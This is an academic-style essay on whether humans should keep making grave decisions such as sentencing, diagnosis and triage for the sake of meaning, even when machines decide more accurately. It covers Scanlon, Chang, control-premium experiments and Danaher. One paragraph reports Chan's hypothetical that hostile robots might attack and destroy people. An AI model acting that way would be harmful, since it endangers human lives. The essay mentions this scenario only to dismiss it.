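Symbolic value depends on what others expect. If competent adults normally make a certain choice for themselves, someone who isn't allowed to make it appears less than competent. The diner at the exotic restaurant might order for herself, and eat worse, to avoid admitting publicly that she knows little about food. A teenager whose mother still picks his clothes may feel humiliated even if she picks them well.

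Any of these values can also be negative. Scanlon would prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because the result might seem to show how he weighs loyalty against merit. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a Nazi makes a mother choose which of her two children will live. It would have been better for her if he had made the choice, because the outcome could not then have seemed to show that she loved one child more. A person may therefore have reason not to want to make some of the gravest decisions herself. Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues on related grounds that one advantage of machines can be that nobody has to bear responsibility for such a choice.

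### Choosing for other people

Nearly all of Scanlon's positive examples are about the chooser's own dinner, home or life. His starting point for moral argument is that people have a very important interest in choosing what they wear and whom they live with, and a much less important one in choosing what other people wear or eat or how they live. He calls such rough rankings "normalized" values. Institutions have to use them because they can't find out what every choice is worth to every individual. A loop requirement is a rule for all judges, so it would have to be based on the normalized value of sentencing other people, and it could not give extra weight to the few judges for whom sentencing matters far more than usual.

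If we assume the machine makes better decisions, the judge's choice loses most of its instrumental value. She has reason to want sentences to depend on her response if that makes them more likely to be just, but under this assumption the machine is more likely to pass just sentences. She is like the diner whose friend knows the cuisine. She may also prefer a particular kind of sentence, but an offender's punishment isn't supposed to satisfy her preferences.

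Representative value is a stronger reason for keeping a person in charge, though only for some deciders. A father choosing a school for his daughter wants the choice to reflect what he knows about her and hopes for her, so he has a reason to make it himself even if a stranger with better data would choose slightly better. The choice expresses a relationship they already have, as choosing an anniversary present does. A judge has no such relationship with the offender, and if she had one, she would have to withdraw from the case. The law tries to keep her tastes and affections out of the sentence. A sentence ought to express the community's judgment of the crime, and a legislature could express that through the standard it sets for the machine. Somebody could reply that condemnation means little unless a person delivers it, but then its value lies in what the offender and the victims receive.

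Jury service shows that deciding about others can have great symbolic value. Laws that kept women off juries insulted them, although the verdicts were about other people. The laws were insulting because men could serve, and abolishing juries altogether would not have had that effect. If a machine takes over sentencing from every judge, no judge loses standing relative to the others. People in general would appear less competent than machines at sentencing, but they already do at arithmetic, and few adults find that humiliating. The symbolic loss would be serious if a court automated only the cases of judges from one group, or if most people came to see the end of human judging as a verdict on humanity. A few judges who saw it that way could not claim that loss on behalf of everyone else without asking them.

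Scanlon thinks paternalistic laws, which limit people's choices for their own good, are likely to seem justified when people who choose badly suffer a very serious loss, when circumstances make them poor at avoiding it, when they lose little opportunity to express themselves, and when the mistake is so common that the law doesn't mark any group as inferior. Automated sentencing could meet all four conditions, though a judge's bad choice harms the defendant rather than the judge. If these conditions can justify restricting people's choices about their own lives, restricting their choices about someone else's life needs less justification.

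Whether a decision concerns one's own life or someone else's also affects what one can demand of institutions. Scanlon holds that an institution is legitimate only if it can be justified to each person affected on grounds that person could not reasonably reject, and that people may reasonably demand to shape their own lives by choosing under fairly good conditions. The judge may demand this for her career, but it doesn't follow that she may demand to shape an offender's next five years, and he has a competing demand to shape them himself.

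*Scanlon on substantive responsibility* agrees with Scanlon that the value of a person's opportunities matters, but argues that he assesses it in the wrong way. It measures that value by the outcomes she can reach and by how well placed she is, given how she tends to choose, to get the good ones and avoid the bad. By that measure, the right to sentence offenders is worth less to a judge who tends to make mistakes, even leaving aside the effects on offenders.

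In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for usually focusing on whether professionals, such as judges and physicians, exercise sound judgment with the software's help. Ji argues that this neglects whether the person subject to that judgment can still understand, question and reshape the decision. The paper takes the term "opting" from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for decisions that transform a person, can't be reversed, and leave her thinking about the life she didn't choose. Deciding whether to plead guilty or accept dangerous surgery often fits this description, and these decisions belong to the defendant and the patient. A rule designed to protect the value of choosing would protect them first, and it could do so without keeping the judge in charge of sentencing.

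### Hard choices

All of this assumes that one option is better and that the machine is more likely to find it. Ruth Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, argues in *Human in the Loop!* that there isn't always a better option. She thinks some choices are hard because the alternatives are "on a par". Each is better in some respects, and a person can compare them overall, but neither is better overall and they aren't equally good. Her example is choosing between having children and devoting oneself to a career.

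Parity would be a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The usual argument that it differs from equality appeals to small improvements. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, illustrates it with a person who could work as an accountant or as a musician. The accountant's job offers more financial security, and the musician's more artistic pleasure. The argument runs:

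1. Neither job is better than the other.
2. The accountant's job with an extra $500 a year is better than the original accountant's job.
3. The accountant's job with an extra $500 is still not better than the musician's.
4. If the two original jobs were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the two original jobs are not equally good.

Chang distinguishes parity from three other things that can make a choice difficult by asking whether the way the options relate to each other makes it permissible to flip a coin. A separate reason to flip one, such as being short of time, does not count.

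| How the two jobs relate | What this means | Is a coin flip permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Neither is better, and a small rise in salary would make one better | Yes |
| Uncertain | One may be better, but the person doesn't know which | Yes |
| Incomparable | No comparison is possible, so reasons can't guide the choice | Yes |
| Indeterminate | "Better job" is too vague to settle the matter, and she may sharpen it either way | Yes |
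| On a par | She can compare the jobs, and neither is better or equal | No |

A person settles a hard choice by committing herself. The musician decides to be someone who puts artistic pleasure before security, and that commitment gives her a new reason to choose music. Kozlovski compares her to an author writing the next line of her own story, and compares people making ordinary choices to detectives looking for the right answer. She could also take a job without committing to it. According to The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024), Chang calls these two responses "committing" and "drifting".

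In Chang's view, current systems can't recognise a hard choice because they rank every option as better than, worse than or equal to another. She proposes designing machines that identify hard choices and hand them to a person. This reason for keeping a human in the loop doesn't depend on people being more accurate than machines. When two options are on a par, neither is better, so keeping a person in charge doesn't lead to a worse decision. In those cases, the most obvious objection to the meaning argument, that a machine would decide better, doesn't apply.

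Chang's proposal is much narrower than a rule that machines may only advise people, which some technologists want and she rejects. She doubts that any government could enforce such a rule, certainly not worldwide, and points out that algorithms already select the news people read and determine who gets a mortgage. Her earlier essay, *How to prevent AI from taking over the world* (2021), lists sentencing felons alongside approving mortgages and trading stocks. On her account, what matters is how the options compare, and even a grave decision can be easy. Kozlovski agrees that high stakes alone are no reason to keep a decision from a machine.

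Few of the mistakes that researchers have found in real courts look like hard choices. The bail judges who misjudged defendants' risk, for example, were not torn between two values. But a sentencing judge may face a hard choice between a short prison term, which protects the public for a while, and long supervision in the community, which gives the offender a better chance of reform. A doctor may also face one when a single transplant organ must go either to the sickest patient or to the one who would live longest with it.

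It is less clear who should make the commitment when the choice is about someone else. The musician lives the life she commits herself to. But if one judge commits herself to reform and her colleague commits himself to protecting the public, two offenders who did the same thing get different sentences because of the kind of people their judges wanted to be. An offender could reasonably resent that. Kozlovski suggests that societies can also face hard choices, such as whether to help the worst off or those who would benefit most. A society that made this commitment in advance would treat like cases alike, but it would do so by setting rules that a machine could then apply.

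Sometimes the person affected by a decision could make it. If two treatments are on a par, the patient has a better claim than the doctor to say which kind of life he wants, and a court could in principle let an offender choose between two sentences that are on a par. Patients competing for an organ can't settle who gets it. Even so, parity gives the strongest reason for human choice when the person choosing will live with the result, and that person is seldom the professional.

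### Vagueness and parity

Many philosophers doubt that parity exists. John Broome argued in the 1990s that the examples show only that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and plucking one hair from such a man doesn't make him clearly bald. Similarly, it may be neither true nor false that the musician's job is better than the accountant's, and an extra $500 may not change that.

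This objection is strong because it explains the same evidence without adding a new relation. The small-improvement argument relies on reading "we can't truthfully say that the accountant's job is better" as "it is false that the accountant's job is better". If the comparison is vague, the first is right and the second is wrong, so steps 1 and 3 fail. The argument would then give no reason to believe in anything beyond better, worse, equal and the vagueness that affects most words.

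Chang replies that people may draw the boundary of a vague concept wherever they like. Whether to call a borderline man bald, for example, is a matter of convenience. But it seems wrong to decide whether to have children by flipping a coin, even when neither option is better. The reply has some force, but people may be reluctant to flip a coin for other reasons. They may suspect that they would find a better answer if they thought for longer, or worry about how they will feel if the choice turns out badly.

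One could also object that one option usually is better, even when people can't tell which. The better-machine assumption makes this objection more pressing, because a machine with better judgment might detect a difference that people miss. The person it called in would then be using commitment to settle a question that had a right answer. Chang's proposal therefore depends on a machine that can distinguish a hard choice from a merely close one, and its designers would have to decide how different two options must be before the machine stops treating them as on a par. Setting that threshold too high would leave people deciding cases that the machine could judge better, while setting it too low would leave them almost nothing to decide.

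If Broome is right, a court that finds it unclear which of two prison sentences is better may make its standard more precise in any reasonable way, and it could let a machine pick the way at random. The remaining reason to use a judge would be that people prefer it.

### What people pay to keep control

Economists have measured people's preference for control by offering them money to give it up. It is hard to separate this preference from the belief that one will do better with control. In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. The experimenters had first asked participants how likely they and their partner were to be right, so the experimenters could tell when someone gave up expected money to rely on their own answer.

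In the experiment described in the 2012 working paper by Owens, Grossman and Fackler, participants, largely students at the University of Delaware, previewed logic questions from their own quiz and from their partner's for fifteen seconds each. They then estimated the chance of a correct answer, under a payment rule that rewarded honest estimates. Next, each participant chose ten times between betting on herself to answer one of her questions correctly and betting on her partner to answer one of his. A winning bet paid $20. The screen showed only her earlier estimates. If she had given herself a 60% chance and her partner 70%, betting on herself was worth 0.6 × $20 = $12 on average and betting on him was worth $14, so by betting on herself she gave up an average of $2 to keep control.

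Participants bet on themselves in 64.9% of the choices. Given their own estimates, they would have done so in 56.4% if they had cared only about money. The average participant was willing to give up between 8% and 15% of her expected earnings from the bets. Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024) followed the same protocol with a different task and again found a significant preference for control.

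Participants varied considerably around this average. In the working paper, whose percentages differ somewhat from the published ones, most behaved as if they had a fixed price above which they would give up control, and the most common price was zero. A little over a quarter would pay something to keep control, and some would pay to avoid it. Overconfidence accounted for about two-thirds of the excess bets on oneself, and a preference for control accounted for the rest. A separate group that chose without estimating or seeing any probabilities bet on themselves more often. Owens and colleagues thought that seeing the numbers had made the other participants less willing to act on their preference for control. If this holds outside the laboratory, judges may be more willing to give up decisions once they can see how often the machine is right.

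Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, studied a situation more like a job. One participant, the principal, could keep the right to choose a project or give it to another, the agent. The choice of project affected what both of them earned. Whoever held the right also chose how much effort to put in, and more effort cost more but made the project more likely to succeed. The principal stated the minimum effort she would require from the agent to hand over the right. At that level, keeping the right and giving it up should have been worth the same to her.

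Each of these options amounted to a lottery, with certain chances of certain sums. In a second part, the experimenters asked the same people how much guaranteed money each lottery was worth to them when it came with no right to decide anything. This gives a measure of what the right itself was worth:

value of the decision right = value of the lottery if she delegates − value of the lottery if she keeps control

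A principal who cared only about money would delegate once the lottery from delegating was worth as much to her as the lottery from keeping control. On average, principals required the lottery from delegating to be worth nearly 17% more. A large majority of them valued the decision right itself. Attitudes to risk can't easily explain this result, because the method uses each person's own valuation of the lotteries.

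The two experiments are good evidence that many people want control for reasons other than its results, but much weaker evidence about what those reasons are. A principal might enjoy power over the agent, dislike depending on a stranger, or want to avoid the regret of having trusted the wrong person. Owens and colleagues varied how much participants knew about their partners and found little sign that the premium was smaller when participants knew more, which is evidence against explaining it by a dislike of unknown odds. In both experiments, the alternative to keeping control was relying on another person. People may be more or less willing to give up control to software.

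A preference for control isn't evidence of meaning, either. Participants paid to bet on their own answers to puzzles, for a prize of $20, and nobody would say that this made their lives more meaningful. If anything, because the preference appears even in such a trivial setting, it probably has little to do with how serious a decision is. A subjectivist about meaning might give the preference some weight, since it shows what people want. But she would still need evidence that people care deeply about making serious decisions, and a willingness to give up a dollar or two is poor evidence of that.

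Owens and colleagues pointed out that people who knowingly pay for control are not clearly worse off for having less money, because they got something they wanted. This fairly defends a participant who bets on herself and loses, since the earnings were hers to give up. It would not defend a judge who kept control to an offender's detriment, and neither experiment tested how much loss people would impose on a stranger to keep deciding.

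## What people lose when machines take over achievement and responsibility

Suppose making a grave decision adds something to a person's life beyond the good the decision does. The second premise of the meaning argument is that automation takes this away and nothing adequate replaces it. Philosophers of technology have mostly described the loss as one of achievement or moral responsibility.

### A doctor who confirms a diagnosis

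A radiologist used to diagnose lung cancer from scans by herself. Now a machine makes each diagnosis, which takes effect when she confirms it. The machine is right more often than she is, so more patients get treatment in time. When she confirms a diagnosis that turns out to be correct, has she achieved anything?

Much of the debate about automation starts from Gwen Bradford's account of achievement. She holds that an achievement consists of a process and a product. The process must be difficult, meaning that it takes a good deal of effort, and it must competently cause the product, meaning that the person understands well enough how her actions bring it about. A lottery winner made herself rich by buying a ticket, but this was luck rather than competence because she had no idea that this ticket would win. The product need not be valuable in itself, so climbing a mountain counts.

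When the radiologist worked alone, a correct diagnosis met all these conditions. If she now glances at the machine's answer and clicks, the process is no longer difficult. She could make it as hard as before, and understand her own reading, by studying each scan and writing down her diagnosis before looking at the machine's. But the causation condition would still fail when she and the machine agree. Her signature would put the diagnosis into effect without making it correct, because the patient would get the same diagnosis if she approved the machine's answer without looking at the scan.

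One might object that people can achieve things that would have happened anyway. Leibniz invented the calculus, although Newton had done so independently and mathematics would have had it without him. But Leibniz's own work produced what he published. The radiologist's work produces a correct reading of the scan, which is an achievement in the way that solving a difficult crossword is, but it doesn't produce the diagnosis on which the patient's treatment depends. Her achievement therefore no longer affects anybody's life, and that effect was supposed to make it more meaningful than solving a crossword.

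Her work can make a difference only when she and the machine disagree. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or no, and out of 1,000 scans both are right about 860, only the machine about 90, only the radiologist about 40, and neither about 10. Working alone, the machine gets 950 right and she gets 900. If she overrules it whenever they disagree, she corrects 40 errors and introduces 90. Even her successes would owe a lot to luck, because she is right in fewer than a third of the disagreements. If she can pick out the cases in which the machine is wrong, correcting it is a real achievement, but then the hospital should keep her for the patients' sake, whatever the work does for her.

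Danaher and Nyholm, who introduced the term "achievement gap", treat achievement as a matter of degree. It depends on how valuable the outcome is, how much the person contributed to it other than by luck, how much effort or practice she put in, and how freely she acted. According to Scripter's summary, achievement gaps open when people no longer play a crucial role in producing valuable outcomes. The radiologist's clinic now produces better outcomes, but she contributes less to them.

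An achievement gap is like a responsibility gap, except that there is nobody to praise rather than nobody to blame. A doctor who confirms a machine's diagnoses may get no credit for the tumours it finds but still be blamed for those it misses, because she signed the diagnosis. Danaher mentions a similar problem with self-driving cars, in which people unfairly blame the user of a system for failures that its owners and designers controlled. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem.

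A law banning the machine would close the achievement gap, since correct diagnoses would again come from the radiologist's own difficult work. But it would make that work less worth doing. Climbing Everest without bottled oxygen is a greater achievement than climbing it with oxygen, and the climbers who choose the extra difficulty also bear the risk. A doctor who gave up a better instrument to make her work harder would deserve no extra credit, because the risk would fall on her patients.

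Perhaps trying to help is meaningful even if someone else succeeds. Knell and Rüther reply that automation can also open what they call a "striving gap", as Scripter reports. A person can't sensibly try to bring about something she knows her efforts won't affect. After the machine has found the tumour, the radiologist can still try to read the scan well, but she can't sensibly try to save the patient by reading it.

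### From moral agents to moral patients

The achievement gap concerns credit for good results. A broader argument, from Danaher, in *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency*, concerns whether people go on acting as moral agents at all. A moral agent understands moral reasons, can act on them, and takes responsibility for what she does. A moral patient is a being to whom others have moral duties, because it can suffer or benefit, but who doesn't set and pursue moral goals of its own. Human beings are both. The argument runs:

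1. Anything that suppresses people's moral agency and brings out their moral patiency threatens some of the foundational values of our civilisation.
2. There is good reason to think that present and future trends in robotics and AI will do this.
3. So there is good reason to think that these trends threaten some of those values.

Danaher thinks people can exercise their agency to different degrees. He agrees that robots can't take away a person's status as an agent, which most philosophers think one either has or lacks, but he compares agency to a muscle that wastes away without use. Someone who reads an argument about charity, tests it, and reorganises her life around it is exercising her agency fully. Small children and some seriously ill people mostly receive what others do for them, and he fears that comfortable adults will come to live more like them.

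He supports the first premise with three examples. In the ethical tradition that began in ancient Greece, a good life consists in developing traits such as courage, honesty and temperance, which takes practice. Liberal states presuppose that their citizens are capable of moral agency, which is why the state may not simply coerce them. Moral progress has largely been a struggle to make people recognise the agency of others, such as slaves and women.

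Only the Greek example is directly about exercising agency. The other two are about having the capacity for it or getting others to recognise that capacity, which robots don't take away. A citizen who never votes and lets his wife make every decision at home has the same rights as anyone else. Danaher predicts that such rights would come to seem less important if people used their agency less, but he gives no evidence for this. He may be right, since people who let software manage their affairs might not mind much if the state managed them too. The meaning argument doesn't depend on this prediction, because it can rely on the Greek idea that acting well is part of living well.

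Danaher mainly defends the second premise. Agency depends on the capacities to take in information, process it, act on it and learn, and engineers design AI to supplement or replace these capacities. A car with a steering wheel extends what a person can do, but a self-driving car without one leaves her nothing to do, although driving used to require her to show concern for other people on the road. Danaher doesn't think this loss matters much by itself, because people can regain agency in another area and may even gain agency overall. He therefore has to show that people are losing the main outlets for their agency at the same time, and he points to three trends.

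If machines take people's jobs, people lose a way to provide for others and develop virtues. A basic income would replace the money but not the opportunity to earn it by producing something of value. People might then turn to public life, but officials there increasingly rely on algorithms, for example to find likely tax cheats. That would leave private life, where software already matches couples and prompts people to exercise.

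The trend towards using algorithms in government matters most for consequential decisions. Danaher considers an official who refuses someone welfare because an algorithm flagged possible fraud. The official exercises only minimal agency in following the recommendation. If he doesn't understand the basis for it, and can't or won't question it, he is "little more than a 'rubber stamp'". At best, only an elite of programmers and designers would keep a meaningful role.

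This argument depends on the official being ignorant and passive, not on a machine having made the recommendation. A radiologist who reads the scan first and is prepared to disagree with the machine is not a rubber stamp in this sense. But if the machine detects patterns that no human can see, she can't follow its reasons, and if it is nearly always right, she has little reason to question it. As the machine improves, it becomes harder for her to play more than a minimal part in approving its decisions without causing harm.

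Deferring to a machine can be a responsible act. An official who spends months checking a system's record, finds that it wrongly accuses fewer people than his office did, and adopts it has made one serious moral decision in place of thousands of small ones. A patient who chooses her surgeon carefully and then goes under anaesthetic hasn't given up her agency either. But fewer people exercise agency when one official can adopt the system for a whole country and everyone else in the office only approves its results.

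How much people lose also depends on how much judgment their work allowed before. An official who checked paper applications against a list of rules, and would have got into trouble for departing from it, had little room for moral judgment. He may lose almost nothing if software takes over the checking. Danaher's argument applies better to judges and doctors with real discretion, and so to fewer people than "civilisation" suggests.

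### Will people hand over their lives?

Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, raised two objections. The first is that the argument assumes the machines will be friendly, or at least neutral. Robots that can replace every worker can also replace soldiers and police officers, so they could attack people. Hostile machines would probably try to destroy people rather than pay them an income, because people would be useless to the machines and would compete with them for resources. People would then have to exercise their agency by fighting. Making the machines incapable of hostility might also make them too limited to replace everyone.

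This objection is weak. Even if hostile machines would rouse people to action, that would not show that friendly machines are harmless, and most governments and companies hope to build friendly ones. The objection does not apply at all to the meaning argument, which is about machines that decide well.

Chan's other objection is more serious. Danaher shows that software will tempt people to let it run their private lives, but not that most people will give in. The wishes that lead many people to refuse Nozick's experience machine might also lead them to refuse an assistant that made all their choices. Chan grants that some who intend to refuse will give in, but he thinks Danaher has to show that most will.

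The experience machine is a poor guide to this because it involves one large, conspicuous decision, whereas people come to rely on an assistant through many small ones, none of which feels like giving anything up. In his later paper on tragic choices, Danaher cites many studies of "automation bias", the tendency to defer to a machine's recommendations to save mental effort. These studies make it plausible that people will defer too much on particular tasks, but they don't show that people will stop wanting to choose their own friends or bring up their own children, so the burden of proof about private life remains roughly where Chan put it.

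Neither objection is about public decisions, where a person's own resistance to temptation matters much less. A woman who dislikes dating software can delete it, but a welfare official usually can't refuse the system his ministry has bought, and the applicant certainly can't. So neither objection refutes Danaher's point about officials. But if Chan is right that people will mostly keep control of their private lives, they can still act and take responsibility there. Although that would be good for people, it would weaken the meaning argument, which requires that nothing adequately replace what officials lose.

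### Other sources of meaning

Danaher, who warned of moral patiency, also argued in *Automation and Utopia* (2019) that work is bad for most people most of the time, and that we should hasten its automation. But he worries about the automation of life more generally, which can block achievement, make the world harder to understand, capture people's attention, manipulate or dominate them, and turn them into passive recipients of well-being. He considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to stay useful, which he finds risky and less attractive than it first appears, or they could retreat to "virtual" worlds, including worlds of games, where they could flourish without being needed.

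Judging doesn't fit neatly into either work or life in general. His complaints about work include steep hierarchies and a lack of autonomy, as Scripter notes, and judges suffer from these less than almost anyone, so the reasons for celebrating the end of warehouse work don't apply to judging. Games don't seem an adequate replacement either. Invented trials in a virtual court might demand as much skill from a retired judge as real ones, but no one would go to prison or be freed as a result.

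Knell and Rüther agree that automation opens achievement gaps, but in *Artificial intelligence, superefficiency and the end of work* they reject games as a sufficient substitute. They propose various kinds of social work and more receptive activities, which might include studying a science or getting to know a piece of music well. Someone who helps a lonely old man through the winter does something that matters to another person, and a game doesn't offer that. They think a life without paid work can be meaningful enough, but this depends partly on people remaining better than machines at caring for one another, or on care being worth more because a person gives it.

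The economist Daniel Susskind questions how closely work and meaning are connected. His review of the theory and evidence, *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023), found that the relationship varies widely, both among workers today and over time. According to Scripter, he suspects that people find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, so that people who grew up without jobs would find it elsewhere.

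Scripter accepts that the connection is contingent but argues that the loss can still do harm. A designer who has built her life around her job can't simply decide to find music fulfilling if she has never learned to play. Her society also treats having a job as proof of being a respectable member, so she may come to see herself as a failure without one. Scripter distinguishes a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life, from a "meaning wipe", the disappearance of a whole kind of source, such as a role or a skill. Rapid automation can bring both. If one court bought a sentencing machine, its judges could apply to another court, but they would lose that option if every court bought one within a year.

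This is a good reply to anyone who suggests that a judge who has lost her job could take up gardening. But a judge who still runs trials keeps her colleagues and her standing. Scripter also limits his argument to a period of transition, and mentions Nick Bostrom's view that the damage may not occur in a world where nobody has had a job for a long time.

To justify keeping sentencing in human hands permanently, an argument would have to identify a loss that later generations would also suffer. Scripter reports that O'Brien, in *All Play and No Work?* (2025), considers a future in which AI takes over whole domains of value, such as the moral, the intellectual and the creative. If machines did all of humanity's moral thinking, people who had never known anything else would still be missing something. But automating sentencing wouldn't hand all moral thinking to machines, just as automating chess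 hasn't ended human thinking.

### What family, art and sport can't supply

Consequential decisions are irreplaceable only if they provide something that other meaningful activities don't. The following comparison assumes that machines haven't taken over those activities too.

| Activity | Can seriously affect someone else's life | The result depends on the person | Gives authority over strangers |
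|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing offenders unaided | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confirming a machine's sentences | Yes | Hardly | Only formally |
| Bringing up a child | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nursing a dying patient | Yes | Yes | Very little |
| Composing music | Seldom | Yes | No |
| Playing a sport | Seldom | Yes | No |

Sport and most art lack the seriousness of sentencing, but family life includes choices as grave as any in court, such as a mother's decision about whether her son should have a dangerous operation. Caring for a dying patient is also serious, and it takes skill and patience. But these activities don't provide authority over strangers, which obliges a person to be fair to people she feels nothing for.

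Authority is an unpromising basis for the claim, because having power over other people doesn't make a life meaningful. If it did, tyrants would lead some of the most meaningful lives. Using power justly can be admirable, but we are assuming that the machine's sentences are more just than a human judge's. A defender could say that judging strangers fairly is a distinct human excellence, and that the world would be worse if nobody practised it. That is plausible, but people would still practise it when they refereed games, divided an inheritance or settled a quarrel between neighbours, though usually with less at stake.

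High stakes don't guarantee meaning either. A driver can kill someone through a moment's carelessness, yet most people regard driving as a chore. Few would want to ban self-driving cars that killed fewer people because commuters would lose a source of meaning. If sentencing a defendant is more meaningful than driving, that must be because it requires deliberation and judgment, which other work can require too.

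Few people other than some judges and doctors ever make high-stakes decisions for strangers. Nearly everyone who finds meaning in life finds it in activities that would remain if machines took over these decisions. This is strong evidence against the claim that nothing can adequately replace such decisions, because that claim implies that most lives already lack something essential. But a judge or surgeon who has built her life around these decisions may find nothing of equal worth to her in the years she has left.

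### Tragic choices

Some grave decisions harm the people who make them, which counts against the assumption that a person who stops making such decisions is worse off. Danaher calls a choice tragic if moral obligations or values conflict, so that the person has to sacrifice one for another, and the sacrifice leaves a moral stain whichever way they choose. His main example is medical triage, including in the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator.

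Some philosophers deny that there are such choices. They argue that a doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 80 and 50, can't have a duty to save both, because nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Others think there is a right answer, such as saving the patient who would gain more years of healthy life. Danaher replies with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If a man believes he married on a Friday and a calendar shows it was a Saturday, he drops the first belief entirely. But if he wants to spend the summer both in Aruba and in New York, and goes to Aruba, he can still regret missing New York. Moral conflicts resemble the second case, because the doctor who saves one patient still feels she owed something to the other.

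The comparison shows that the doctor's regret persists, but not that she did anything wrong. Someone who accepts the calculation of healthy years can say that her regret is natural but mistaken. Danaher answers that the burden is real even if the conflict only seems irresolvable, and that is enough for the question of how deciding affects a person's life.

Danaher describes three ways of coping. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, which spares them distress but requires them to ignore the truth. They can accept the responsibility and live with it, which many people admire, though others may blame them harshly for a choice that had no good outcome. Or they can delegate the choice, but delegating to another person only moves the burden, and may concentrate it. Facebook's content moderators, for example, look at traumatic material so that its users don't have to. A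 machine that doesn't suffer could take over the choice with less harm. Danaher concludes that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap, but he stresses that this is not always so and that some systems make tragic choices harder.

Triage illustrates one reason for his caution. Somebody has to tell the machine whether age counts, and by how much. That person makes a tragic choice about thousands of patients without seeing any of them.

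Delegation would still be a relief for the doctor at the bedside, which reverses the second premise. If deciding who gets the ventilator would distress her for years, leaving the decision to a machine doesn't deprive her of something that made her life better. A defender of the premise can answer that a meaningful life needn't be comfortable, and that escaping the burden is itself a loss. Danaher gives part of this reply when he warns that people who always delegate never develop moral agency, and may go from delegating tragic choices to delegating all the others. Nobody would feel the doctor's regret if a machine allocated the ventilator, and that regret may also be valuable in itself, as a way of acknowledging that the patient who died mattered as much as the one who lived.

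The warning about lost abilities is an argument against delegating every decision. A doctor who hands over a few terrible choices each year still has plenty of moral decisions to practise on. The argument about regret is better, but it is not clear that a doctor must have chosen a patient's death in order to acknowledge him. She can still sit with his family, explain what happened and grieve for him, and she may be more honest with them if she isn't also defending her own decision.

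As with Chang's hard choices, if neither patient's claim outweighs the other's, leaving a tragic choice to a competent doctor doesn't make the decision less accurate. Doctors will differ about whether the meaning they find in making the choice is worth the pain. Some would feel that they had abandoned their patients if they let a machine choose, and others would be grateful never to have to choose again. A hospital could let each doctor decide whether to make these choices herself, but under a rule requiring a human in the loop, even doctors who would rather not choose would have to.

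## Who pays when a less accurate human decides

Under the better-machine assumption, a machine gets more medical decisions right than doctors do. It has no advantage when a doctor must give the last ventilator to one of two patients with equal claims, but most medical decisions aren't like that. If a hospital keeps its doctors in charge to preserve meaning in their lives, its patients suffer from the extra mistakes. According to the third premise of the meaning argument, the loss of that meaning is grave enough to justify limits on automation despite those mistakes.

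### Twenty clinicians and 10,000 cases

In a hypothetical hospital, twenty clinicians decide 10,000 cases a year, such as which patients with chest pain need immediate treatment. The clinicians are wrong in 6% of cases, and a machine would be wrong in 4%. Keeping the clinicians therefore means 600 errors a year instead of 400, an extra 200, or ten per clinician.

The 200 is a net figure, because the clinicians and the machine won't always be wrong about the same patients. Perhaps 300 patients would get a wrong decision either way, 300 only from the clinicians, and 100 only from the machine. Switching to the machine would then help 300 people and hurt 100.

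Let G be what a year of deciding is worth to one clinician, over and above whatever she would do instead, and let c be the average harm that an error does to a patient, on the same scale. Keeping the clinicians does more good than harm only if

20 × G > 10,000 × (0.06 − 0.04) × c

Dividing by twenty gives G > 10c. In general, the condition is

G > cases per clinician × (human error rate − machine error rate) × c

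and the hospital breaks even when the two sides are equal. Say that the average error costs a patient a month of avoidable illness. A year of deciding then has to be worth more to each clinician than ten months of illness cost the people who suffer them. G doesn't include everything she values in her work, since she would still examine patients, explain their treatment and comfort them. It includes only what she would lose by no longer deciding.

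Nobody can really measure meaning in months of illness, but the condition shows what a defender of the premise has to believe. A clinician could ask herself how many strangers she would leave ill for a month to keep this part of her job for another year. The number she would have to accept to defend the premise depends heavily on the gap between the error rates.

| Clinicians' error rate | Machine's error rate | Extra errors a year | Extra errors per clinician |
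|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 4% | 200 | 10 |
| 5% | 4% | 100 | 5 |
| 4.2% | 4% | 20 | 1 |
| 4% | 4% | 0 | 0 |

If the clinicians are as accurate as the machine, any gain in meaning is enough to justify keeping them in charge, provided that they cost no more and take no longer. An accuracy gap of 0.2 percentage points means one extra error per clinician, which some people might accept. The hospital might not even know about the gap, because luck alone could easily produce a difference that size if the clinicians and the machine each decided a separate 10,000 cases.

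The gap can also widen. If engineers reduced the machine's error rate to 2% while the clinicians stayed at 6%, each clinician would make twenty extra errors a year. A permanent rule whose harm seemed acceptable when a legislature passed it could become very harmful within a few years.

The number of extra errors depends as much on caseload as on accuracy. At the original gap in accuracy, a specialist who decides fifty cases a year instead of 500 makes only one extra error, so keeping people in charge for the sake of meaning does less harm in slow, rare decisions than in a busy emergency department. The severity of the errors also matters. If the machine's mistakes were on average one and a half times as harmful as the clinicians', 400 of them would do as much harm as 600 of theirs. Clinicians who see the machine's advice might do better than either alone, but this would have to be measured.

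### Higher stakes raise both sides

People who want to keep humans in charge usually care most about the gravest decisions. To see whether meaning supports them, it helps to look at a single decision. If v is the meaning that one decision gives the person who makes it, the condition becomes

v > (human error rate − machine error rate) × c

With the original error rates, each decision has to give the clinician meaning worth more than 2% of the harm that an error would do. Higher stakes increase that harm, but they may also increase the meaning, because a decision about someone's life plausibly means more to the clinician than a decision about a rash.

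If the meaning a clinician gets from making a decision rises in exact proportion to the stakes, the stakes don't affect whether she should hand it over. Suppose the meaning is always worth 1% of the harm at risk. She should then hand the decision over when the accuracy gap is 2 percentage points and keep it when the gap is half a point, whether the patient might lose a week's work or his life.

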